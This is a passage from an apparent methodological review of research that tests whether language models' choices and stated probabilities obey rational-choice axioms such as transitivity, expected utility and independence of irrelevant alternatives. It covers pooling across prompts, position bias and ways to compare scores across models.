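| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
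| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral (3B) | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GLM-4.5 base | Not reported | 10.1% | 87.4% |

These results are evidence against the idea that coherence grows with scale. The small Llama and Ministral models did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which passed 58.6% of sequences. Reasoning also helped less consistently than the GPT-5.4 results suggested. It helped Opus and Nemotron slightly but lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate by almost nine points.

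The pass rate is hard to interpret on its own because a model can pass a sequence by giving the same answer to every version. Opus with reasoning probably passed many sequences this way, since it had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of upward trends. Reasoning also reduced the share of upward trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may also come from flat sequences.

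GLM-4.5 base has the opposite problem. The researchers read its preferences from log-probabilities, while for other models they counted answers at temperature 0. Log-probabilities almost never tie, as counts often do, so even a tiny dip makes a sequence fail. This may explain why the base model passed only 10.1% of sequences even though 87.4% showed an upward trend.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom and most coherent about life and species. They suggest that this is because models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But the test had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, which is too few to support this explanation.

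The researchers' own predictive test supports a more moderate view, that the models responded to the improvements but not reliably enough to get all seven steps in order. They fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model chose the ladder statement and one in which it chose the rival, the fitted model gave the first trial the higher probability of a ladder choice 91.8% of the time. The figure fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the versions' positions on the ladder.

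The two papers' results are compatible, because a fitted utility can describe a model's broad ranking well and still be wrong about small differences. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders contain no gambles, so they do not test expected utility directly. But calculating the value of a gamble from fitted utilities requires the differences to be right.

### Stated probabilities

Expected utility also requires coherent beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 50% probability to no rain. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth 60 cents to the model, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 50 cents. If the model bought both at those prices, it would spend $1.10 and always get $1 back. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

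Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if those probabilities violate the laws of probability. Andrews turns this into a score, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes. Here the score is 0.05, because the bettor makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets. Coherent probabilities score 0, even if they are absurd, such as a 90% chance of rain every day in the desert.

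Paleka and colleagues (2025), whom Andrews cites, found substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts by language models, even models that reason at length. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

A model could state coherent probabilities and have sensible preferences, but ignore those probabilities when it chooses. *Subjective expected utility* theory requires one set of beliefs and one utility function to explain all of the model's choices. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found an exact test of whether budget choices meet this requirement.

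In their setting, a buyer divides a budget between assets that each pay $1 in one possible state of the world. Suppose the states are rain and dry weather next Saturday, and the buyer faces two separate problems with the same information about the weather:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 | $200 |
| Price of $1 if it rains | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Price of $1 if it stays dry | $0.40 | $0.60 |
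| Payout bought for rain | $120 | $170 |
| Payout bought for dry weather | $70 | $220 |

*New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains the idea behind the test. A buyer who dislikes risk will buy a larger payout in one state than in another only if that state is more likely or money in that state is cheaper. In problem 1, the buyer gets more money for rain although it costs one and a half times as much, so she must think the chance of rain is at least 60%. In problem 2, she gets more money for dry weather although that now costs more, so she must think the chance of rain is at most 40%, and no single belief fits both choices.

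These purchases satisfy GARP. The second portfolio would have cost $190 at the first problem's prices, so the buyer couldn't have afforded it with $100. Some utility function therefore fits both purchases, but no subjective expected utility function does.

The general condition comes from how the buyer divides her last dollar. At the best portfolio, an extra dollar of spending must be worth the same in every state, so

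μ(s) × u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ × pₜ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s, xₜ(s) is the payout bought for that state in problem t, and pₜ(s) is its price. The marginal utility u′ is how much one more dollar of payout is worth, and λₜ is how much one more dollar of budget is worth.

Nobody can observe μ, u′ or λ directly, but the test can make μ and λ cancel. It uses a list of pairs of payouts in which the first payout is larger than the second. Each state appears as often on the first side as on the second, and so does each problem. Dividing the equation for the first payout in each pair by the equation for the second, then multiplying the results, cancels the beliefs and the budget terms and leaves only prices and marginal utilities. Since extra money is worth no more to a risk-averse buyer when she already has more, the product of the price ratios cannot exceed 1.

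In the example, the pairs are $120 for rain against $70 for dry weather, and $220 for dry weather against $170 for rain. The product is

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 2.25

which violates the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that choices satisfy the condition for every such list if and only if a subjective expected utility with risk aversion fits them. A computer can check all the lists at once with a linear program.

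The test is stricter if the probabilities are known. The researcher divides each price by its state's probability and no longer needs to balance the states. With two equally likely states, even a single purchase can fail the test, because a buyer should never want more money in the more expensive state. Researchers could probably score the risk tasks in earlier budget experiments on language models this way without collecting new answers.

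### Grading a violation

Andrews proposes a score, E, that works like the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). One payout counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e. E is the largest e that removes every violation. In the weather example, multiplying $220 by 170/220 gives $170, which removes the second comparison and therefore the violation, so E is 170/220, or about 0.77. A score of 1 means the choices satisfy the condition exactly.

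E can be high even when the implied beliefs are far apart. If the buyer had bought $197 for rain and $202 for dry weather in problem 2, E would be 0.98, but her choices would still imply a chance of rain of at least 60% in one problem and at most 40% in the other. An older measure, by Echenique, Imai and Saito, handles this case better. It is the amount by which beliefs or prices would have to change between problems to make the choices fit expected-utility theory. In the example, this change is the same whether the second portfolio is $170 and $220 or $197 and $202. But the measure uses only the order of the payouts and can jump when that order changes. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) applies tests of this kind, with a measure of distance from the theory, to people's choices of portfolios.

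Andrews wrote in August 2026 that no such test on language models appeared to exist. The closest evidence Andrews cites comes from Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities and then for decisions, and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. This could mean that the models choose inconsistently, or that they do not report the beliefs they act on.

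Helzner measures conformity to subjective expected utility with a statistical model, which assumes that a language model chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). He estimates α together with the language model's beliefs and utilities. An α of 0 means random choice, and a very large α means that the language model nearly always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

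Helzner tried this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about coloured balls in urns. He varied the temperature to see whether α would change, and found a clear effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. In simulations, the method estimated α fairly precisely but could barely separate beliefs from utilities. Adding gambles with known probabilities narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%, although it should have helped more.

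This score complements Echenique and Saito's test but cannot replace it. Helzner's statistical model assumes subjective expected utility plus noise, so a low α could mean that the choices were random or that they consistently followed a different rule.

### Ambiguity aversion

One such rule is *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Tak and colleagues tested it with two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. The model chose an urn and won a prize if the ball drawn from it was red. Most models nearly always chose the urn with the known mixture, a much stronger preference than people usually show. Olmo 3's chat version mostly chose by the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem to have no preference.

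Choosing the known urn when red wins does not by itself violate subjective expected utility, since the model may believe that the other urn has fewer red balls. But if it also chooses the known urn when black wins, it would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is contradictory because one of them must come up. The prompts that Tak and colleagues describe pay for only one colour, so the model's choice could still reflect a belief that the unknown urn has fewer red balls. That belief isn't very plausible, since nothing in the prompt suggests it, but asking about both colours could rule it out.

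A chooser who violates the theory in this way can still follow a clear rule. *Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989, allows a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability in that range that is worst for it. If the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red, a bet that pays $30 on red is worth $9 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black. Either bet on the known urn is worth $15. Andrews notes that some people might want this caution in a system that faces real uncertainty.

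Subjective expected utility also rules out reasonable differences in need. If it rains, the buyer in the weather example might need her first $150 more urgently, perhaps to repair a leaking roof, and care less about any money beyond that. A weaker version of Echenique and Saito's condition allows the utility of money to depend on the weather, and her two purchases satisfy it. A researcher who finds a low E should therefore check these weaker theories before calling the model incoherent. Economists have developed tests of maxmin expected utility for finite sets of budget choices.

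## Combining scores across prompts, presentation orders and menus

Researchers usually ask a model each question in several ways, varying the wording, the order of the options or the menu. They can combine the answers by *pooling*, which means averaging the model's choice probabilities across prompts and scoring the averages. They can also score each prompt's answers separately and average the scores, which can give the opposite result.

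### How pooling hides and creates cycles

Suppose that under one wording a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. Under another wording it makes the opposite choices, also 90% of the time. Averaging over the two wordings gives a 50–50 split for every pair. The pooled data therefore satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity, which only requires choice rates of at least half, and the mixture model, even though the model's choices were strongly cyclic under each wording.

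Pooling can also create a cycle. In this example, the model has a perfectly consistent ranking under each of three wordings:

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 (ranks A, B, C) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Wording 2 (ranks B, C, A) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Wording 3 (ranks C, A, B) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The averages form a cycle and fail weak stochastic transitivity. In voting theory this is *Condorcet's paradox*, in which a group's majority preferences form a cycle even though every member's preferences are transitive. *Extracting preference relations from data* describes the paradox as a central issue in tests of transitivity.

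Averaging choice probabilities across just two prompts can produce a cycle, even when the probabilities for each prompt fit a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking x, y, z and the second fits y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which favor x over y, y over z, and z over x.

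The mixture model is different, because pooling sets that all pass it can never produce a failure. A set of choice probabilities passes if it is a weighted average of the lists of ones and zeros that represent the rankings. Call the list for ranking k rₖ. If two sets p and q pass, with weights wₖ and vₖ, then

½(p + q) = Σₖ ½(wₖ + vₖ) rₖ

The new weights are still non-negative and add up to 1, so the average also passes. This means the passing sets form a convex region. The averages in the table pass the mixture model, though only just. Pooling can turn failures of the mixture model into a pass, as the cycle and its reverse show, but it cannot turn a full set of passes into a failure.

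Psychologists often pool answers across people and questions because each person gives only a few answers. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* points out that pooling assumes there are no differences between the people or between the questions. Researchers who can read a language model's choice probabilities from a single prompt have much less need for that assumption.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

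Wasson and colleagues measured the effect of pooling in an experiment run between January and April 2026. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. All five models had reasoning switched off. Each sentence describes a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The descriptions come in six blocks of decreasing severity. In the most severe block, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). In the mildest, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better.

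With 21 pairs of principles, six blocks and two orders, each model faced 252 prompts, which make 12 sets of choice probabilities. The researchers tested each set, then averaged each model's 12 sets and tested the averages:

| Model | Sets passing weak stochastic transitivity | Sets passing the high-certainty model | Sets passing the mixture model | Pooled: weak / high-certainty / mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
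| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Pass / fail / pass |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Pass / fail / pass |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Pass / fail / pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Pass / fail / pass |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Fail / fail / fail |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

The clearest case is Gemini, whose average passed the mixture model even though none of its 12 sets did. The four models that passed after pooling also had similar pooled rankings, with violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that models from four companies share one stable moral ranking.

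Wasson and colleagues call this ranking an artifact of averaging. Their explanation is convincing for the mixture model, because averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, where the model is easy to satisfy, but it is less convincing for weak stochastic transitivity. If the pooled majorities were random, they would form a ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so luck cannot explain four passes out of five, and the averages must reflect some real tendency.

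That tendency may have little to do with moral principles. Human raters had scored every description for wrongness, and averaging their scores over the six blocks gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The pooled ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini agrees with this order on 18 of the 21 pairs. A model that chose only by how bad each act was, without ranking principles, could produce much the same result. Wasson and colleagues warn that their rankings may be sensitive to these differences in severity.

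They also write that the pooled rankings did not match any individual set. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders. The average therefore fairly describes at least some of GPT-5.2's choices.

Pooling made four models look more consistent than they were, but it made Llama 4 look much less consistent. In Llama 4's 12 separate sets, 14 of the 420 triads are cyclic (3%). In its pooled data, 11 of the 35 triads are cyclic (31%), which is more than the 25% that coin flips would produce on average.

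A set fails if it contains even one cycle, so the pass rates make cycles look common. Across all five models, only 39 of the 2,100 triads in the 60 sets are cyclic, which leaves 98.1% free of cycles. This percentage, rather than the pass rate, is comparable with results from studies that score triads separately.

### When the ranking changes with the order

Reversing the order of the two descriptions should not change which is worse. But in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, it changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triads. It changed whether the set passed weak stochastic transitivity in eight combinations and whether it passed the mixture model in five.

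The figure of 26 combines trivial changes with drastic ones. In 14 blocks, the model had a transitive ranking in both orders, so the two rankings can be compared pair by pair:

| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
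| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept nearly the same ranking, while the other three models almost completely reversed theirs. If a pair changes places when its order is reversed, the model must have chosen the same slot both times. In its worst block, Gemini therefore chose by slot in 20 of 21 pairs, and yet its choices were perfectly transitive in each order. Since always picking the first option can produce a perfect ranking, passing a transitivity test in one order is poor evidence of a stable one. (Mislabelled answers in the reversed runs would produce the same pattern, so it would be worth rerunning a few of these prompts.)

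### Mirrored menus as a form of pooling

Buchanan and Foster correct for position bias by taking half the difference between a pair's log-odds gaps in the two orders. This is also pooling. Suppose a model favours the first slot by 5.0 logits when portfolio X is there and by 4.8 when portfolio Y is there. The corrected gap is

½(5.0 − 4.8) = 0.1

in favour of X. The model picks the first slot more than 99% of the time in both orders, but the transitivity score treats this pair as a preference for X, exactly as it would treat a pair in which X won easily from either slot. If a model's position bias is strong enough, its transitivity score depends entirely on small remainders like this one.

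Researchers can keep the disagreement visible in several ways. Wasson and colleagues score each order separately. Tak and colleagues count a change of answer as a failure of completeness, and Liu and colleagues give sensitivity to order its own score, called commutativity. A researcher could also record a preference only when the same option wins in both orders, and treat every other pair as a tie. That would keep most of the benefit of mirrored menus without counting a gap of 0.1 as a full preference.

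When Buchanan and Foster train models on menus of three portfolios, they penalise the model if its average gap over all six orders is wrong. Errors in different slots could cancel out in that average, so they add a second penalty for the spread around the target. Studies that only measure models could also report both the average gap and the spread.

The result can also depend on whether a researcher averages gaps or probabilities. The two averages always favour the same option when there are only two presentations, but they can disagree when there are three or more. Suppose the gap between A and B is 6 under one wording and −2 under each of two others. The average gap is 0.67, which favours A and corresponds to a 66% chance of choosing it. But the model's chances of choosing A under the three wordings are 99.8%, 12% and 12%, which average only 41%. The average probability is the chance that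 a user would see the model choose A if the wording were picked at random. The average gap gives extra weight to the wording with the largest gap in either direction.

### Three wordings of the portfolio question

Buchanan and Foster repeated their tests on the seven open-weight models with two other prompts. The original begins "You have two options for your annual financial portfolio." The compact version cuts most of the conversational text and gives each portfolio's figures in a short list. The neutral version asks the model to "select" instead of "choose" and calls the options portfolios. The menus are identical in all three. The transitivity index changed as follows:

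| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.893 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.901 |

A different model gets a perfect score under each wording. Gemma 4 ranks sixth of the seven models under the original wording and second under the neutral one, while Gemma 2 falls from fourth to last. The researchers read these scores from the logits, so sampling error does not explain the changes.

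Small differences between these scores can represent a large change in the number of cycles. Gemma 2's score of 0.890 corresponds to 12 cycles in 109 directional triads (triads in which the first two choices leave a cycle possible), while its original score fits 2 cycles in 138, or 1 in 69. The number of directional triads also changes, so the three scores for one model do not cover quite the same triads.

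Label invariance scores varied even more. Ministral's score rose from 0.088 to 0.725 with the compact wording, but was 0.294 with the neutral wording. Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.836 to 0.400 with the neutral wording. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (14B) were stable, scoring 0.002 or less throughout.

Scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) are lower than for transitivity, but rewording the prompts changes the models' IIA ranking less. No model's IIA score moved by more than 0.16, and the same four models ranked in the top four under every wording. When nearly every model scores above 0.95 on transitivity, a few extra cycles are enough to change the ranking.

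The Llama experiment by Song and colleagues showed a similar dependence on format. Percentages with dollar signs produced six of the 11 violations, and fractions with dollar signs produced none. The researchers could see this difference because they tested the six formats separately. They pooled the two orders of each pair, which hid any effect of order.

### Choosing a rule for combining scores

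The *mean* of the separate scores is the easiest summary. It suits a user who will ask a question once and cannot predict its wording, provided that the tested wordings resemble the ones people use. However, the mean hides variation. For example, Gemma 2's mean transitivity score over the three wordings is 0.942, but its score under one of them is 0.890.

The *worst case* matters more when someone else can choose the wording. If a model prefers A to B under one wording and B to A under another, a trader can charge it a fee to swap B for A, reword the question, and charge another fee to swap back, without needing a cycle of three options. But the lowest score can fall but never rise as a researcher tries more prompts, so worst cases from studies with different numbers of prompts are not comparable. If a model had a 90% chance of passing under each wording, independently, it would have a 73%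 chance of passing under all the wordings in a set of three, and only a 12% chance in a set of twenty.

The *share of prompts that pass* is easy to interpret when the test is pass/fail, as in Wasson and colleagues' 36 out of 60. Applying it to a graded score requires a cut-off, which can exaggerate small differences. Gemma 2 and Ministral have almost the same mean (0.942 and 0.943) and worst case (0.890 and 0.893). But with a cut-off of 0.95, Gemma 2 passes under two of the three wordings and Ministral under one, because Gemma 2's middle score is 0.951.

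None of these three rules detects a model that is perfectly consistent under each wording but ranks the options differently from one wording to the next. In the earlier example with three wordings, the mean, the worst case and the share passing would all be 1. But if each of the three comparisons used a randomly chosen wording, the answers would form a cycle a third of the time.

Andrews proposes writing several descriptions of each formal problem, putting all the answers in one data set, and counting any violation that arises between descriptions as a real violation. This is the right standard for a claim that a model has a single utility function, since a model with such a function would give the same answer however the question was phrased.

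How much a disagreement between prompts affects the score depends on the axiom. If a model gives the same event two different probabilities, a bettor can always profit by selling it a ticket at the higher price and buying one back at the lower (a Dutch book). But if two wordings of the same budget lead a model to buy different baskets, each using the whole budget, the baskets cost the same and neither is strictly revealed preferred. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) then treats the model as indifferent, and the two choices violate GARP only in combination with other purchases. A study of budget choices should therefore also compare the baskets directly.

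Counting every disagreement between wordings can be too strict. A nearly indifferent model might choose A 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under another, which flips its majority choice even though its behaviour has hardly changed. Reporting the average difference in choice probability between wordings, along with the number of flips, would distinguish this model from one that goes from 95% to 5%.

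### Differences that deserve separate scores

Some changes in a prompt give a sensible chooser a reason to answer differently. *For Love or Reward?* gives an example from an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and either a parent or a stranger. Violations of GARP, as measured by the money pump index, were small when the researchers treated giving to parents and giving to strangers as separate goods, but much more severe when they pooled the two sets of choices. The violations grew because people cared who received the money, and pooling ignored that.

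The same thing can happen with a model that plays several roles, such as a cautious pensioner and a gambler, so Andrews recommends testing consistency only within a single role.

This recommendation fits with counting disagreements between paraphrases, because a paraphrase changes nothing that the chooser should care about. The same is true of swapping the labels, reversing the order or replacing "choose" with "select", but not of changing the role, recipient or purpose. The severity blocks in the moral experiment are harder to classify. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a model may reasonably rank the principles differently for serious and trivial offences, so a change of ranking between blocks is not necessarily a fault, whereas a change between presentation orders is.

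Deciding which differences matter requires a judgement about the subject, which a researcher could misuse. Almost any inconsistency disappears if the data are divided into small enough batches, since a single choice cannot be inconsistent on its own. The safest practice is to choose the batches before seeing the answers.

### The weight of easy menus

An average over menus also depends on how many of them are easy. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, position never decided the choice on easy menus, where one portfolio was better on both attributes, but it decided 14% of trade-offs and 42% of near-ties. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall rate is 19%. If trade-offs and near-ties remained equally common, the same model's rate would be under 6% with 80% easy menus and 28% with none.

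Transitivity scores have the same problem. A third of the pairs in Buchanan and Foster's triads are easy comparisons. If those pairs made up 60 complete triads, with the middle portfolio always labelled b, all 60 would be directional. A model that always chose the better portfolio in them would never produce a cycle there. If Gemma 2 did so, its 12 cycles under the neutral wording would all come from the other 49 directional triads, and its score on those would be 0.76, compared with 0.89 overall.

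Drawing new menus by the same method will not reveal this dependence. Over ten random draws from the portfolio grid, Qwen 3 (8B)'s average bonus for the first position stayed between −1.06 and −0.92 logits, which looks very reliable. On menus that the researchers selected to estimate utility as precisely as possible, the average bonus was +0.30 logits. Reporting separate scores for easy, moderate and close comparisons would let readers weight them to suit their own purposes.

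### Confidence intervals when triads share pairs

The triads behind a transitivity score usually share pairs, so they contain less data than the same number of independent triads. Each of Wasson and colleagues' sets has 35 triads but only 21 choice probabilities, one per pair, and each pair belongs to five triads. Suppose a model ranks seven principles consistently, except that it chooses the bottom one over the top one when it compares them directly. That one answer creates five cycles and lowers the share of triads without a cycle from 100% to 86%. If the model instead reverses two neighbours in the ranking, it creates no cycles.

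The cycles in the moral experiment seem to cluster. Llama 4 had five in a single set, and three of them involve the same pair, authority and loyalty. If the 39 cycles had been spread independently over all the triads, about 31 of the 60 sets would have had no cycles, but 36 had none. Formulas that treat triads as independent would count Llama 4's five cycles as five separate pieces of evidence. This problem grows with the number of options because each pair appears in more triads. The 82,160 triads in the study of the judging model JEV come from 3,160 pairs, each of which appears in 78 triads.

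For sampled answers, the solution is to simulate new answers for the pairs and recalculate the triads from them. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between smells, does this for one triad at a time. The researchers drew 10,000 versions of each triad's three preferences from the measured averages and standard errors, then counted how many satisfied strong, moderate or weak stochastic transitivity, or none of them. To get an interval for a whole score, a researcher would redraw all the pairs and recalculate every triad from the same draw, so that a change in one pair affects every triad it belongs to.

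This precaution matters because the standard of proof for intransitivity should be high. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that claims of intransitivity in individual people require evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

When researchers read probabilities from the logits, repeating the prompts would give the same answers. The uncertainty is about how the model would respond to other menus or wordings, so each independently chosen group of questions should count as one observation. GPT-5.2 passed weak stochastic transitivity in 10 of its 12 sets, which came from six blocks, each presented in two orders. The two orders of a block use the same descriptions, so the results should be counted by block. Both failures came from one block, so GPT-5.2 passed five out of six, and a standard 95% interval for its pass rate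 runs from 36% to almost 100%. Treating the 12 sets as independent tests would narrow that interval to between 52% and 98%.

Buchanan and Foster use 540 pairs for 180 triads, three for each, which largely avoids the problem of shared pairs. Ordinary intervals are therefore a reasonable approximation, although some portfolios appear in several triads. If Gemma 2 had 2 cycles in 138 directional triads under the original wording, the interval for its share of triads without cycles is about 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 under the neutral wording. The difference is unlikely to result from which triads the researchers happened to choose.

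These intervals apply to one wording at a time. Only three scores, 0.986, 0.951 and 0.890, are available for estimating Gemma 2's average across wordings in general. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for that average starts at 0.82 and extends past 1, the highest possible score. Narrowing it much would require more wordings rather than more triads.

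## Comparing scores between axioms and between models

In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Qwen 3 (14B) scores 0.983 for transitivity and 0.322 for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The transitivity index depends only on which option the model prefers, while the IIA index depends on how strongly the model prefers it. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the model satisfies transitivity much better than IIA.

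### Direction and strength

Suppose a model prefers A to B by 2 logits and B to C by 2 logits. If each option had one fixed utility, the model would prefer A to C by 4 logits, but suppose the actual gap is 2.35. The ranking is still A, B, C, so the triad gets the maximum score for transitivity. However, the gap is 1.65 logits smaller than fixed utilities imply, and the IIA formula converts a discrepancy of that size into a score of 0.32. Buchanan and Foster use this discrepancy as a penalty when they fine-tune models, but they do not report it as a score.

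IIA could equally be scored as a yes-or-no check of whether adding a third portfolio changes which of the first two ranks higher. A shift of 1.65 logits cannot reverse their order if they started 4 logits apart. Qwen might score close to 1 on this check, but the published averages are not enough to calculate its score.

Transitivity scores are also lower under strong stochastic transitivity, which depends on the sizes of the majorities, than under weak stochastic transitivity. For example, the judging model JEV met the strong condition much less often than the weak one.

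The indices also have different chance levels. The table gives the score of a random program that divides its probability almost equally among the options, with tiny random differences on each menu. The last column assumes that researchers read the probabilities from the logits.

| Index | What it measures | Graded? | Random program | Changes with temperature or scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability of answering with a listed label | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
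| Label invariance | How evenly the model splits identical options | Yes | 1.00 | Temperature yes, scale not necessarily |
| Monotonicity | Whether the better option is ahead | No | 0.50 | No |
| Transitivity | Whether the third choice agrees with the first two | No | 0.50 | No |
| Continuity | Whether the preference switches along a path | No | 0.99 | No |
| IIA | How far a third option shifts the odds | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
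| CCEI (budget choices) | How far budgets must shrink to remove all violations | Yes | Depends on the budgets | Temperature, through sampled answers |

The random program gets a perfect score on three indices because it has almost no preferences that a label or a third option could change. A high IIA score can therefore mean either that a model's preferences are stable or that they are weak.

### Converting the IIA score to utility

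If adding a third option shifts two models' utilities by the same amount, the logits shift more in the model with the larger scale parameter κ (more logits per unit of utility), so that model gets the lower IIA score.

Among the seven open-weight models, the ranking by IIA score is almost the exact reverse of the ranking by κ. Only Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B) are out of place, and the rank correlation is −0.96. To remove the effect of scale, one can work backwards from the IIA score I to the shift that would produce it, ln(2/I − 1), and divide by κ. The result is in percentage points of expected return:

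| Model | IIA score | Shift in logits | κ | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 0.75 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.2 |

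Between the two measures, Gemma 4 goes from the worst of the seven models to the best, and Llama 3.1 (8B) goes from the best to the second worst. Gemma 2 does badly on both, so a small κ does not guarantee a high IIA score.

This rough calculation from published averages could be badly wrong for Gemma 4. The IIA index flattens out as shifts grow, so a few very large shifts barely lower the average score. If Gemma's shifts were spread evenly between 0 and 11.4 logits, its average score would still be 0.122, but its average shift would be 5.7 logits, or 3.8 points of return. A more uneven spread could raise Gemma's average shift above Llama's. Neither this calculation nor the IIA scores therefore establish which model's preferences are more stable.

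The estimates of κ are also uncertain. When Buchanan and Foster estimated κ from randomly chosen menus, instead of menus chosen to make the estimate precise, it rose in all seven models, from 1.48 to 2.03 in Gemma 4 and from 0.31 to 0.46 in Qwen 3 (8B). Using these values lowers the shifts by 6% to 32% but leaves the models in the same order.

The result for Gemma 4 also holds under the two alternative wordings of the prompt. Under every wording, it has the lowest IIA score of the seven models and the smallest shift in points of return (1.8, 1.6 and 1.3). Llama 3.1 (8B) has the highest IIA score under the original and compact wordings, but its shift is 4.2 points under the original wording, 9.9 under the compact one and 10.9 under the neutral one. A small error in κ would change the last two figures a lot, because κ is only 0.02 or 0.03 in those cases.

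The hosted models do not follow the pattern as closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a κ of 1.044, the second highest of the twelve models, and an IIA score of 0.802. Its shift is about 0.4 points of return, the smallest of the twelve. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between κ and the IIA score is −0.58. Scale strongly affects the score, but a model with a large κ can still score high if its utilities shift little.

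The same conversion changes the comparison for label invariance. Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 have the two best scores, but the gap between identical portfolios is worth about 8.6 points of return for Llama and 1.6 for Gemma 2.

### The scale sweep

Buchanan and Foster tested the effect of scale more directly. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same nearly risk-neutral preference, with target values of 1, 2 and 4 for κ. The estimated values matched the targets almost exactly.

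| Target κ | IIA | Label invariance | Continuity | IIA shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.994 | 0.933 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.740 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.783 | 0.28 |

All three models scored 1.000 for monotonicity and transitivity, so those two indices do not distinguish between them. The IIA index, however, shows a sharp drop.

Scale alone accounts for only about a third of that fall. If the shift had stayed at 0.10 points of return, quadrupling κ would have lowered the IIA score to about 0.80. Because of the index's shape, multiplying every shift by four could not have lowered the score below 0.79, however the shifts were distributed. The rest of the fall must come from larger shifts in utility.

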